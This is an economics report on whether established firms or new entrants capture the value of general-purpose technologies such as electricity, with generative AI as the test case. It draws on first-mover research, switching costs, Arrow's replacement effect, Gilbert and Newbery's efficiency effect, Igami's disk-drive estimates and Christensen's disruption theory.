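# Whether Incumbents or Later Entrants Capture the Value of a New General-Purpose Technology, with AI as the Test Case

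## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A few technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer, have spread through almost every industry and changed how those industries work. Economists call them general-purpose technologies. The gains from such a technology are split among firms that were already in business, new firms set up to exploit it, and the customers of both. Economists, historians and investors have argued over that split for most of these technologies, and they have argued over it for artificial intelligence since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022.

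The standard definition of a general-purpose technology comes from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, a 1992 working paper that the *Journal of Econometrics* published in 1995. Under this definition, which Jovanovic and Rousseau restate in a chapter comparing electricity with information technology, a general-purpose technology spreads to most sectors, keeps improving, which keeps lowering its users' costs, and prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it.

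Electricity meets all three criteria. Factories, offices, railways and homes adopted it, though slowly: it took almost thirty years to reach half of American households. Power stations grew larger and more efficient, and the price of current fell for decades. Electricity also made other inventions possible. Factory owners could put a small electric motor on each machine and arrange the machines in the order of the work, where earlier they had lined them up along shafts driven by a single steam engine. Other firms invented the refrigerator, the washing machine and the radio. A new drug for one disease may earn billions and still not meet the definition, because no other industry builds on it.

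The OECD paper *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* concludes that generative AI appears to have all three properties, but calls the evidence early. AI may also have a property that the older examples lacked. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of the Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem* (Jacobides et al., 2021) points out that using an AI system can produce data that improve it, whereas running an electric motor does not make the motor better.

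The third property is the one that makes the division of gains hard to predict, since most of the inventions that give the technology its worth come from people other than its inventor. Bresnahan (2012), in *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse*, put this in a small model. Call the first invention A and the later one B; A might be the power station and B the refrigerator. The inventor of A spends r on research and earns V(A) from A alone. If B also exists, the two together yield an extra value V(A,B), and the inventor of A gets some share s of it. The inventor's net return is then

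V(A) − r + s · V(A,B).

Bresnahan leaves open what sets s, which might be patent law or the price at which one inventor sells to the other. He also doesn't assume that the inventor of B gets all the rest, because bargaining between the two can waste part of the joint value.

### Value created and value captured

Suppose a firm spends 20 to make a product and sells it for 30 to a buyer who would have paid up to 100. The sale creates value of 80, the gap between what the product is worth to the buyer and what it costs to make. The buyer keeps 70 of that (100 minus 30), which economists call consumer surplus, and the firm captures the other 10. In this report, value capture means only the part of the value created that a firm keeps as profit, as opposed to what goes to customers, suppliers and workers.

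Suppose a firm spends 20 per unit on a product that a buyer values at 100. The firm would like to charge 99, but a rival usually prevents this. *Value-Based Business Strategy* (Brandenburger and Stuart, 1996) defines a firm's added value as the value everyone creates with the firm present, minus what they could create without it. Under certain conditions, the firm can capture no more than its added value. Say a rival also spends 20 per unit, on a slightly worse product that the buyer values at 85. Without the first firm, the buyer and the rival could create 65. With it, they can create 80. The first firm's added value is therefore 15, and it can charge at most 35 before the buyer does better elsewhere. If the rival's product were just as good, the first firm's added value would be zero and the price would fall to 20, so the firm would earn nothing from a product that was as useful as before.

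People who disagree about who is "winning" in AI often have different quantities in mind, and at least four are in use.

Revenue is the easiest measure to find and the least informative, partly because the same money is counted several times. Suppose a law firm pays $20 for an AI application. The application's seller pays $12 of that to the company that supplies its AI model, which pays $9 to a cloud company for computing, which spends $5 on chips. The four suppliers report a total of $46 in revenue, although the customer spent only $20.

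Profit is closer to value capture, but it depends on what the accountants include. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed a prospectus for a sale of shares in October 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan 2026) reports that the company took in that sum in the first half of the year and made a net loss of $80.7 billion. Most of the loss, $72.4 billion, was an accounting charge that arose because investors thought more highly of the firm, which made its convertible notes more valuable. Its operating loss for the same six months was $693 million, and after it also left out pay in shares and non-cash gifts to charity, it showed a profit of $1.6 billion. Things are simpler at Nvidia, the chip designer, which turned more than half of its revenue into net profit in the quarter that ended in October 2026.

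Market value is what investors will pay for all of a firm's shares, so it is mainly a forecast of future profits. Press reports in the autumn of 2026 said that Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, based on profits it had hardly begun to make. Market value also mixes up size and growth, since a startup can multiply its value a hundredfold in a year when an incumbent gains far more dollars. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the investor Elad Gil noted in *AI: Startup Vs Incumbent Value* that a 10 percent rise in Google's share price was then worth $130 billion, almost seven times the value of the design-software company Figma.

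Consumer surplus does not appear in anyone's accounts. Someone who uses a free chatbot to sort out a tax problem may gain a good deal while adding nothing to revenue. Economists have to estimate the surplus by asking or inferring what people would have paid, and it can be the largest of the four.

### The layers of the AI industry

AI reaches its users through a chain of suppliers, and each layer of the chain has its own competitors and customers. The four layers that matter most here are chips, cloud computing, models and applications. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, includes a fifth layer for data and the tools that prepare them.

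Nvidia and AMD design the chips that do the arithmetic for most AI, and specialist manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC make them. Cloud companies buy the chips in bulk, install them in data centres and rent out computing power. *Unpacking the AI supply chain*, a survey of the industry's structure, gives Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud as examples. The model layer consists of firms, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that develop large general models which others can adapt to many tasks. Applications are the products that people use. Some, such as ChatGPT, come from the model developers. Others, such as Cursor for programmers and Harvey for lawyers, come from firms that rent a model and build around it. Older software companies also add AI to what they already sell, as Microsoft has done with its office programs.

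The chain uses two kinds of computing throughout, training and inference. In training, the developer makes a model by feeding it enormous amounts of text and other data and adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, until it predicts well. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers. Amazon named its Trainium and Inferentia chips after these two jobs.

A developer pays for training before it has sold anything, and the bill is the same whether a thousand people or a billion use the model. Once paid, it is a sunk cost, meaning that no present decision can undo it. Inference costs money every time somebody asks a question. Developers usually measure and price it by the token, a unit of text equal to about three quarters of an English word. If a developer spends $1 billion on training, then pays $2 in computing for every million tokens and sells them at $5, it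 has to sell about 333 trillion tokens to recover the $1 billion. If another firm offers an equally good model at $3, the developer may still do best to match that price, since $3 covers the $2 computing cost, but it will need three times the sales to recover the training bill.

### Who counts as an incumbent

An incumbent is a firm that had an established business before the new technology arrived. An entrant is a firm new to a given market, whether it comes early or late. Both terms are relative to a market, and in AI the answer changes with the market.

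OpenAI, which began in 2015, is an entrant compared with Google but an incumbent compared with a startup that opened in 2025. Google had the search engine, the data and the research staff when OpenAI began, and Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI has a famous product and many millions of users. Nvidia had sold graphics chips since the 1990s, so it is an incumbent in those, but it had no established business in cloud computing. Amazon is an incumbent in cloud computing and an entrant in chips. Microsoft was established in office software and cloud computing but, according to TechTalks' *How the AI arms race moved from smart models to full-stack infrastructure* (2026), "failed to become the definitive frontier model lab itself".

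The largest firms now commonly operate in several layers. Frost and colleagues used companies' annual filings to count how many of the five layers each big American AI firm was active in. The average rose from two in the early 2000s to three to four now. They found that OpenAI and Anthropic lead in models but have little to sell in chips or cloud computing.

Ties between the firms also make it harder to separate incumbents from entrants. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it. The big listed firms took part in nearly 70 percent of recent investment deals for AI model companies. When an established firm owns a stake in a startup, both gain if the startup's value rises.

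"Startup" is a narrower term than "entrant", and some well-known estimates depend on the difference. Gil defines a startup as a company that a particular wave of technology created or sped up. He guesses that startups captured about 20 percent of the value of the mobile internet and incumbents 80 percent. He counts Apple as an incumbent because it was decades old when it began selling phones. But Apple was new to the phone market, where it overtook Nokia, an established phone maker. A study of whether established phone makers kept their market would count Apple as an entrant, which would move a large part of the 80 percent to the entrants' share. Gil calls his definition imperfect. His figures estimate how much value new companies captured, which is what an investor in startups wants to know.

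### Three answers and a narrower question

Most writers on the subject give one of three answers, or a mixture.

One view is that established firms will keep most of the gains. In 2021, before ChatGPT, Jacobides and his co-authors found that a handful of very large technology firms dominated the supply of AI. These firms used AI in their own search engines and social networks and owned the computing power that everyone else needed. Frost and colleagues add that AI requires large upfront investment and then rewards scale. They also argue that a firm active in several layers of the AI supply chain can bundle its products and move into the next layer sooner than its rivals.

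Another claim is that new firms will take a larger share than before. Gil thought that nearly all the value from the previous round of AI, the image recognition and recommendation systems of the 2010s, had gone to incumbents. He expected startups to do better with language models because the technology was so much stronger that a newcomer could build a product good enough to overcome an incumbent's advantage in customers and capital. He acknowledged that incumbents might still take most of the total value because of their size.

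The remaining answer is that most of the gains will go to customers. Jerry Neumann, a retired venture investor, argued this in a 2025 essay for Colossus, comparing AI with the shipping container, which transformed world trade but made hardly anyone in shipping rich. He says competition drove down freight rates, and the gains went to companies that shipped their goods in containers, such as IKEA and Walmart, and to their shoppers. More generally, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept only about 2 percent of the gains from their innovations.

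The customers in the container story were mostly companies, some of them established firms in their own markets. A bank that cuts its costs with AI is both a customer of the AI industry and an incumbent in banking. Whether it keeps the saving or passes it on depends on the other banks. The third answer is compatible with either of the first two, since it is about the split between sellers and buyers, and the others are about the split among sellers. Neumann expects customers to gain most and the largest technology companies to end up owning the few surviving model developers.

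The narrower question is whether the steep fall in the price of running a model of any given ability favours startups over firms with large existing cost bases. Some people argue that it does, because a firm that starts today buys its AI at today's price, while an older competitor carries the expense of everything it built earlier. For an AI developer, "cost base" mainly means data centres and past training runs, much of it sunk. For an established software company or law firm, it mostly means staff, offices and older systems, which the firm keeps paying for every month.

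It also matters whose costs fall and what happens to prices afterwards. In the earlier example, suppose the cost of making the product drops from 20 to 5 for both the firm and its rival. If the firm cuts its price from 30 to 15, it passes on the whole saving and still earns 10 on each sale. Pass-through is the share of a fall in costs that reaches customers as lower prices, so a cut to only 24 would be a pass-through of 40 percent. But the rival's lower costs limit the firm's price to 20, so it could not charge 24. If only the firm's costs fall, the ceiling stays at 35 and the firm can keep the entire saving.

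## First movers, later entrants and which of them last

Arguments about incumbents and startups often confuse a firm's age with its order of entry. Both new firms and firms established in other markets may enter a new market early or late.

| | Established in another market | New firm |
|---|---|---|
| Early | RCA, a radio maker, in colour televisions (1954) | Amazon in online retailing (1994) |
| Late | IBM, the leading mainframe maker, in personal computers (1981) | Google in web search (1998) |

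The RCA and IBM examples come from *Pioneer Advantage*, a 1993 study of 50 kinds of product by Golder and Tellis. Lieberman and Montgomery use the other two as examples of an early startup and a late one in *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, a 2012 handbook chapter. Even these cases are open to dispute. CBS had a colour television system before RCA, but it could not receive the existing black-and-white programmes, and it failed. Ünekbas, in *Do First-Mover Advantages Last?*, a 2023 essay on competition law, places Amazon after eBay, although Amazon opened its site in July 1995 and eBay started that September.

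Early entrants are often strong firms too, so it is hard to tell whether timing or strength helped them. *Entry Timing Strategies* (Fosfuri, Lanzolla and Suarez, 2013) describes a study by Klepper and Simons of American television makers. Firms that had made radios were more likely to survive than other entrants, and the larger and more experienced firms also entered earlier. They may have lasted because they entered early, or because they already knew how to make and sell electronics.

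### What a first mover gains and what it pays

The usual list of advantages comes from *First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988). A first mover may take a lead in technology, by winning a patent race or by lowering its costs as it gains experience. It may also secure scarce assets, such as good sites or raw materials, before rivals want them. Its customers may face switching costs, which are the money, time and trouble of moving to another supplier. An office that has trained its staff on one program and bought add-ons for it is unlikely to switch to a slightly better one.

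In 1998 the same two scholars added network effects, which arise when a product becomes more useful as more people use it, as a telephone does. In their 2012 chapter they also stress that a place in customers' minds is one of the scarce assets. They argue that a pioneer is unlikely to gain anything from being first in a market with none of the four mechanisms.

Going first also has disadvantages. Followers can free-ride on the pioneer's spending to develop the product and teach people what it is for. Edwin Mansfield's studies, which Lieberman and Montgomery cite, found that imitators could copy a patented innovation for about 65 percent of what the pioneer had spent, and that they copied 60 percent of such innovations within four years. Followers also see which design customers settle on, so they avoid spending money on the wrong ones.

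A pioneer's own investments can also hold it back. An early start gave Docutel a strong position in automatic teller machines, but banks came to want machines that were part of a wider system for transferring funds electronically. Computer companies sold them that system, and Docutel dropped out of contention.

### How pioneers have fared

For years the best-known evidence favoured going first. Much of it came from PIMS (Profit Impact of Market Strategy), a database in which companies reported on their own business units. Among 371 consumer-goods businesses, pioneers had an average market share of 29 percent, early followers 17 percent and late entrants 12 percent. Among 1,209 industrial businesses the figures were 29, 21 and 15 percent. About 70 percent of market leaders in the database were pioneers.

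Golder and Tellis distrusted these figures. Businesses in PIMS could describe themselves as "one of the pioneers", and 52 percent did so, including several competitors in the same product category. Some may have been mistaken, since employees of a successful old firm can easily believe it was there at the start. The database also included only surviving firms.

That last flaw, survivor bias, can greatly inflate estimates of pioneers' market share. Suppose ten firms each pioneer a different market. Five fail, and the other five each hold 30 percent of their markets. The average share is 30 percent if a study counts only the survivors, but 15 percent if it includes the failures as zeros.

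To find the failures, Golder and Tellis read about the products in 450 old articles and 125 old books. This turned up firms that a modern survey would miss or misplace. In the 1960s, for instance, *Financial World* described Howard Johnson's as a "pioneer in restaurant franchising", a phrase that might make a reader today think of McDonald's.

In a comparison of pioneers in 36 product categories, about 47 percent had failed, meaning that the brand had stopped selling in that category. The average pioneer held 10 percent of its market, or 19 percent counting only survivors. Four of the 36 still led their markets. Among products launched after the Second World War, the median pioneer led for five years.

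The result is more striking because they chose samples that favored pioneers. One of the three came from a list of brands that had mostly kept their lead from 1923 to 1983, and another consisted of products with famous pioneers. They attributed about half of the gap between their 10 percent and the 30 percent in earlier work to survivor bias. They thought the rest probably arose because surveys had mistaken successful early firms for the first ones.

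Whether a firm counts as a pioneer can depend on how narrowly one defines its market. Kay (1998), in *Why the last shall be first and the first shall fade away*, treats Xerox as the first firm into photocopiers. According to Golder and Tellis, 3M was selling a copier in 1950 and Xerox followed in 1959, by which time about 30 firms were making them. Lieberman and Montgomery object that Xerox pioneered the plain-paper copier, which they regard as a separate market. Golder and Tellis had anticipated this objection, arguing that if every improved version starts a new category, every leader becomes a pioneer and no evidence could count against pioneers' advantage. Even if Xerox were counted as a pioneer, the number of pioneers still in the lead would rise only from four to five.

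Golder and Tellis also looked at "early leaders", the firms with the largest share while a market was first growing quickly. These firms had a failure rate of 8 percent and an average share of 28 percent, and just over half still led their markets. Blank (2010), in *Why Pioneers Have Arrows In Their Backs*, calls them "fast followers" and recommends their approach to startups. On average, though, they entered 13 years after the pioneer, which is slow, and the gap was five years even for post-war products. Golder and Tellis also chose these firms because they had already come out ahead, so the group leaves out every follower that entered at the same time and failed. Because of this survivor bias, this time in the followers' favour, the study does not prove that followers win.

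Most of this evidence concerns market share, which a firm can gain by selling at a loss. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*, VanderWerf and Mahon showed in 1997 that studies were much more likely to find an advantage for first movers if they measured success by market share. The advantage disappeared once VanderWerf and Mahon excluded market share and several other design choices they doubted.

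Boulding and Christen (2003) returned to the PIMS data in *Sustainable Pioneering Advantage?* to compare the profits of pioneers and later entrants. They adjusted for firms choosing when to enter, so that the effects of being a good firm were not mistaken for the effects of being early. Pioneers earned more than later entrants for about 12 to 14 years, but less after that, because their higher costs outweighed their continuing advantage with customers. Patents, a strong market position and customers who learned little about rival products could together keep a pioneer ahead permanently.

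Whether such a pioneer did better overall depends on how heavily future profits are discounted. Suppose it earns $1 million a year more than a follower for 13 years and $1 million a year less forever after. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the early advantage is worth $7.1 million today and the later shortfall $2.9 million, so going first pays. At 5 percent, the figures are $9.4 million and $10.6 million, so going first doesn't pay. These figures also overstate how well pioneers do, since they describe only firms that survived long enough to appear in the database.

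The studies that account for firms' abilities are the most informative about incumbents and startups. *Swift and Smart* (Franco, Sarkar and colleagues, 2009) followed makers of computer disk drives from 1977 to 1997, as several new generations of drive replaced one another. Established makers were as likely as newcomers to pioneer a new generation. Entering early helped the firms with the best technology, which survived longest. Pioneers with weak technology did worse than late entrants, and even worse than firms that stayed out of the new generation.

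Strength outside technology can matter as much. Finkelstein (2002), in *First-Mover Advantage for Internet Startups*, notes that 200 American online cosmetics companies started up within four years, while Estée Lauder and L'Oréal, which already had the brands, went on dominating the market. For large established companies, Marvin Lieberman now favours following quickly once someone else has paid to create the market. He thinks a small startup has little choice but to pioneer a market or at least a niche within one.

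### When an early lead can last

The kind of market each pioneer entered may explain these mixed results. Suarez and Lanzolla (2007), in *The role of environmental dynamics in building a first mover advantage theory*, argue that the advantage depends on how fast the technology and the market change. If the technology changes slowly, a later entrant finds it hard to offer anything better. If the market grows slowly, the pioneer has time to find and serve each new group of customers. Fast-changing technology lets rivals offer a superior product, and the pioneer's patents on the old one give little protection. A fast-growing market adds customers faster than a small pioneer can serve them.

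An article on the business-news site Zawya (2005) applies the argument to particular products. Hoover benefited from slow change in both its technology and its market. It sold an upright vacuum cleaner from 1908, and in 1930 fewer than 5 percent of households had one. Sony's Walkman personal stereo used mature technology in a fast-growing market, and Sony still had about 48 percent of that market after ten years. Netscape, an early web browser, faced rapid change in both technology and market, and Microsoft soon overtook it.

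Some of the examples are weaker than the theory. Golder and Tellis found that Panasonic sold a personal stereo in 1970, nine years before Sony. Lieberman and Montgomery list sewing machines as a market in which the first mover could keep its lead, but Singer, the lasting leader, entered in 1851, two years after four other firms. They also concede that "fast" and "slow" are only loosely defined, which makes it easy to classify a market to fit the theory once the winner is known.

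Mobile phones provide a better test. Gómez, Lanzolla and Maicas studied European operators as the industry moved from second-generation (2G) to third-generation (3G) networks. The 2G pioneers had led in market share and profit, but UCLA Anderson Review reports that they lost both advantages when 3G arrived. This is what Suarez and Lanzolla would expect, and it agrees with the disk-drive study, because a new generation of technology gives latecomers another chance to start level.

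The investor Peter Thiel went further in *Zero to One* (2014), advising founders to seek a last-mover advantage. By this he meant making the last big advance in a market and then collecting profits for many years. He reasoned that most of a young company's worth lies in profits a decade or more away. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a firm that earns $10 million a year for five years and then disappears is worth $38 million today, while one that earns nothing for five years and then $10 million a year for twenty years is worth $53 million.

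The arithmetic is sound, but it is little use as advice because nobody can tell at the time which move will be the last. Ünekbas sympathises with the idea and observes that no Big Tech firm was first in its core market. Google came after AltaVista, and Facebook after Myspace. But he chose those firms because they won, so we can't tell from them how many late entrants lost. He also describes Facebook losing young users to TikTok, which suggests that Facebook was not the last mover in its market.

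Late entrants with nothing new to offer get fewer repeat purchases and less from their marketing than pioneers do, according to Kellogg Insight's *The Second Mover Advantage*. *Late Mover Advantage* (Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi, 1998) reports that late movers that overtake pioneers tend to bring a better product or a better way of selling it. Gillette passed the pioneer in safety razors by repeatedly improving its razors. Lieberman thinks entering late is probably a poor goal.

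### The order of firsts in generative AI

Golder and Tellis separate three meanings of "first". An inventor develops the important technology, a product pioneer builds the first working model, and a market pioneer is the first to sell. In chatbots, Google was the inventor, and OpenAI has the best claim to be the market pioneer. Google researchers published the paper that introduced the transformer in June 2017. By 2021 Google had shown LaMDA, a model that could hold a conversation, but it did not offer the public a chatbot, partly because it was reluctant to disturb its search business. OpenAI began selling developers access to GPT-3 in 2020 and released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022.

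Anthropic came later still. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and it released its Claude model in March 2023. It launched a product for large companies in September 2024, about a year after OpenAI did, and a programming assistant, Claude Code, in 2025. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, had been selling a rival assistant, Copilot, since 2022. Even so, sales to businesses made Anthropic one of the industry's largest sellers of models, according to its prospectus. Generative AI therefore has firms in all four cells of the table: GitHub was early and established, OpenAI was early and new, Google was established but late with its chatbot, and Anthropic was late and new.

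A lead in technology did not keep rivals out for long. Google had published its central invention, the transformer, and by 2023 all eight researchers who wrote the paper had left the company, several to start AI firms. Lieberman and Montgomery expect a pioneer's knowledge to leak through several channels, including research papers and departing employees. They also cite data on 46 major product innovations, for which the average time before a competitor entered fell from nearly 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products launched between 1967 and 1986. ChatGPT faced competition from Claude and Google's Bard less than four months after its launch.

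Each new generation of models then gave later entrants another chance to compete, much as new generations of disk drives had. Anthropic could sell a better model than GPT-3 without first selling an equivalent. But several of its founders had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI, so its success is stronger evidence that skill matters than that lateness alone does no harm.

Being first with a chatbot did not give OpenAI control of computing power, the obvious scarce asset for an AI developer. Microsoft supplied OpenAI, but Amazon and Google also had data centres and good reason to back someone else. Both invested in Anthropic and rent computing power to it. OpenAI did better at becoming well known, and many people who have never compared chatbots know ChatGPT by name. This can matter even when products are alike. Lieberman and Montgomery describe a study of discount grocery chains in Trondheim, Norway,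 where shoppers kept favouring the first chain although its stores were essentially the same as its rivals'.

AI technology and its market are both changing quickly, which should make early leads short if Suarez and Lanzolla's argument is right. OpenAI's record as a pioneer is still too short to test this. ChatGPT turned four in November 2026, and the median post-war pioneer in Golder and Tellis's sample led for five years. The profit advantage that Boulding and Christen found would last until between 2034 and 2036, if it applied here at all.

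### What it costs to switch models

Switching costs differ between people who use chatbots and companies that build on models. Someone who uses ChatGPT can open an account with a competitor in a few minutes and keep using both. If they leave ChatGPT, they may lose their conversation history and whatever it has stored about their habits and preferences. That loss grows with use, which makes the chatbot harder to leave. Network effects are weaker, since a chatbot's answers don't get better when a user's friends have the same app. The first mover does get data from more users, though, which may help it improve.

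To send requests to another supplier's model, a software developer may need to change only a web address and the name of the model, because many suppliers accept the format that OpenAI introduced. But instructions written for one model may produce worse answers from another, and any customised version of the old model stays with its supplier, so the developer has to rewrite and test until the results are good enough. A large company may also need a new security review and contract. If it buys models through a cloud marketplace, as many of Anthropic's customers do, it can often try another developer's model under its existing agreement.

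Much of the cost of switching models is about the same however heavily the customer uses them. Suppose a rival offers an equally good model for 20 percent less, and rewriting and testing would cost $50,000. A company that spends $1 million a year on its current model would save $200,000 a year and recover that cost in three months. A company that spends $100,000 a year would save only $20,000 and need two and a half years, by which time newer models would probably have replaced both. Switching costs may therefore protect an early supplier's small accounts better than its large ones, although a large customer with hundreds of separate programs to test would find switching harder than this example suggests.

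Research on other markets also gives no general rule that switching costs favour the first mover. Fosfuri and colleagues cite a model by Capone and others in which switching costs always help early entrants if customers want similar things. If customers want different things, switching costs help early entrants only when there is plenty of room for further innovation. Buyers of AI models include programmers, banks and schoolchildren, whose needs differ widely, but there is certainly room for innovation.

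A later entrant can also pay the switching cost itself. A developer that spends $2 on computing for tokens it sells at $5 would spend $20,000 to give the smaller company $50,000 of free use, enough to cover the rewriting and testing.

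## Why established firms hold back from or fail at a technology that threatens their products

Firms partly choose when to enter a market, and established ones often come late to a technology they could have sold early, as Google did with chatbots. Scholars explain such delays in two ways. The firm may be right to wait, because the new product would take sales from the old one. Or it may want the new business but pursue it badly. A firm that holds back on purpose can change course as soon as a rival appears, but a firm that can't do the new thing well will stay behind even after it recognizes the threat.

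### What the incumbent stands to lose

Suppose an incumbent is the only seller in its market and earns a profit of 100 a year. Someone can now develop a new product that does much the same job, and profits then depend on who sells it.

| Who sells the new product | Incumbent's yearly profit | Entrant's yearly profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 0 |
| The incumbent, alongside the old product | 120 | 0 |
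| The entrant, against the old product | 20 | 70 |

An incumbent that earns 100 a year and expects no rival gains only 20 by developing a new product that raises its profit to 120. An outsider that would earn 70 from the product gains the full 70, because it has no existing profit to replace. If development costs the equivalent of 50 a year, only the outsider develops the product, although either firm could make it. Economists call this the replacement effect because most of what the incumbent would earn from the new product replaces money it already earns. Software firms that charge for each employee using their programs face this effect when an AI product would let their customers manage with fewer employees.

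*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) introduced the idea, now called the replacement effect, for inventions that lower production costs. Arrow compared a monopolist that no newcomer could challenge with an independent inventor who charges royalties to a competitive industry. The inventor gains all the profit the invention makes possible, while the monopolist gains that profit minus what it was already earning. Arrow proved that the inventor always has the stronger incentive. As inventions get larger, the difference between the two gains grows until it equals the monopolist's old profit, but the ratio between them shrinks, so the replacement effect is proportionally weakest for the largest inventions. For example, if an invention would bring anyone 1,000 a year, a monopolist that already earns 100 still gains 900.

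Arrow's ranking can also reverse when the invention is a new product and the monopolist can keep selling the old one beside it. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that this requires the new product to be of higher quality. In the example, if selling both products brought in 180 a year, the incumbent would gain 80 even with no rival, while the outsider, competing with the old product, would still gain only 70.

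IBM's behaviour in the 1960s fits Arrow's account well. Showalter and Edelson describe in *Captured Innovation* how IBM, facing strong competition in electronic computers, launched the System/360 in 1964, a family of machines that could all run the same software. It made much of IBM's own range obsolete. IBM's yearly earnings rose from $431 million to $934 million in five years, yet its president, Thomas Watson Jr., resolved never to repeat the exercise, objecting that "we obsolete virtually our entire installed revenue base at one time". He made it a policy not to announce any technology that would take up more than a quarter of IBM's production. By then IBM was on its way to more than 80 percent of the mainframe market, so it had less to fear from rivals and more to lose by replacing its own machines.

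### When a rival would do it anyway

In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery changed one assumption by supposing that the incumbent knows an entrant will patent the new product if it doesn't. The incumbent then earns 120 with the patent and 20 without it, so the patent is worth 100 to the incumbent and 70 to the entrant, and the incumbent will outbid the entrant. This is the efficiency effect. The incumbent's old profit of 100 no longer affects its decision because it loses that profit either way.

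Write M for the incumbent's profit from selling both products, and D_I and D_E for the profits of incumbent and entrant when they compete. The incumbent has more at stake if

M − D_I > D_E, or equivalently M > D_I + D_E.

Here 120 is greater than 20 + 70. Competition would destroy the extra 30 in profit, mostly by lowering prices. One firm that sells both products could always charge the prices that two competitors would have charged, so M is normally at least as large as their combined profit. The two are equal if the new product makes the old one worthless, since whichever firm wins then earns 120 and the other earns nothing. M is smaller only if the incumbent is bad at running the two businesses together.

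Most incumbents think a rival might launch the product but are not certain of it. If p is the chance that an entrant will launch it even if the incumbent does not, the incumbent's stake is 20 + 80p, which exceeds the entrant's 70 only when p is above five eighths. If the incumbent puts the chance at a quarter, its stake is 40. The same firm can therefore be right to shelve a product one year and right to spend heavily on it the next because entry has become more likely, even if the technology has not changed.

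Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that their result depends on a hidden assumption that nobody can sell a patent after winning it. If the entrant's patent is worth 70 to the entrant and 100 to the incumbent, both gain from a sale at 85. Salant showed that when such sales are possible, the firm that is better at research wins the race, and the incumbent can buy the patent. But incumbents do use patents to keep rivals out. Ceccagnoli found that incumbents with market power, and those facing a threat of entry, raised their returns on research by patenting substitutes for existing technologies before competitors could.

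In Gilbert and Newbery's argument, the firm that spends most is certain to get the invention. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, replied with a model in which research only improves a firm's chances. In that model the incumbent invests less than the challenger and wins the patent less than half the time, because it keeps collecting its old profit until someone succeeds and so has less reason to hurry.

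Using the same numbers, suppose each firm would need ten years on average to succeed, the first to succeed keeps the product for good, and firms discount future profits at 10 percent a year. The example ignores the cost of research. Success is worth 1,200 to the incumbent, the present value of 120 a year forever. But the incumbent's position before anyone succeeds is already worth 800, because it earns 100 a year while it waits and may still succeed first, so success adds 400. For the entrant, success is worth 700 and waiting is worth about 233, so success adds 467. The entrant therefore has more reason to speed up.

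If each firm needed only two years on average, the figures would be 473 for the incumbent and 382 for the entrant, so the incumbent would have more reason to hurry. In a short race, the threat to its old profit outweighs the benefit of collecting that profit a little longer. But if the invention wipes out the old product, the entrant has more to gain from speed however short the race, because the prize is the same for both firms and the entrant has no old profit to lose.

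### How much the old profits mattered in disk drives

Theory does not settle the balance between these forces. Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, measured them among makers of hard disk drives, the industry from which Clayton Christensen had drawn his theory of disruption. Igami used a trade annual that listed the world's manufacturers, and focused on the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998. Both sizes went into desktop computers, so they competed directly.

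Across all the changes in disk drive size, only about half of the established makers ever produced the next size, and those that did were about two years behind the newcomers. This comparison makes newcomers look more successful than they were, because it leaves out those that never made a drive. Igami's model therefore also includes firms that announced a drive but never shipped it.

Igami looked for the costs that would make firms' actual decisions sensible. He first used prices, sales and storage capacities to estimate how readily buyers would switch between drive sizes, which determines how much a maker's new drives would take sales from its old ones, an effect called cannibalisation. He then worked out production costs, and from these what a firm would earn with any given number of competitors. In the model, an established maker chooses each year whether to leave the industry, carry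 on, or pay a one-off cost to add the new drive, while a potential entrant either pays its own one-off cost or gives up. Igami searched for the one-off costs that best matched firms' actual choices. Finally, he reran the model with one force removed at a time. To remove cannibalisation, he split each established maker into two independent firms, one with the old drives and the other free to make new ones.

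Igami's study found that cannibalisation accounted for at least 57 percent of the gap in innovation between incumbents and entrants, while the other forces helped incumbents. A 2013 draft estimated that the gap would have been 59 percent wider if incumbents had ignored the chance to get in ahead of rivals. It also estimated that incumbents' one-off cost of innovating was less than half that of entrants, and that with equal costs the gap would have been about five times as wide.

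The newcomers' cost includes the cost of setting up in the industry, most of which they could recover by selling the business, so Igami allows that newcomers may have been better at innovation itself. He also assumes that all firms correctly foresaw demand and production costs, so a maker that misjudged the new drive would appear in the model to have a high cost of switching. Since the estimated cost is low, such errors were probably small on average.

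Igami's result seems to conflict with the finding by Franco and others that established disk-drive makers were as likely as newcomers to pioneer a new generation, but both can be right if a few established makers led each change and most of the others lagged. Franco and others looked at which firms were among the first, while Igami looked at how quickly whole groups of firms moved.

### Disruption

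Christensen's 1993 history of the same manufacturers, *The Rigid Disk Drive Industry*, gives a different explanation. It describes leading firms that quickly developed new components when their biggest customers needed them, but ignored the smaller markets where new firms were selling drives of a different design. Those drives improved rapidly until they were good enough for the leaders' own customers.

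*Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) restates the theory that established firms improve their products faster than customers' needs grow, until they offer more than many buyers can use. This overshoot leaves room for simpler, cheaper products. Most innovations are "sustaining" ones, which improve a product in ways existing customers already value, and incumbents usually win with those. A disruptive innovation starts out worse by those customers' standards but appeals to others because it is smaller, cheaper or easier to use. It may enter at the bottom of an existing market, as small steel mills that melted scrap did, or reach people who had no such product before, as Sony's transistor radios reached teenagers.

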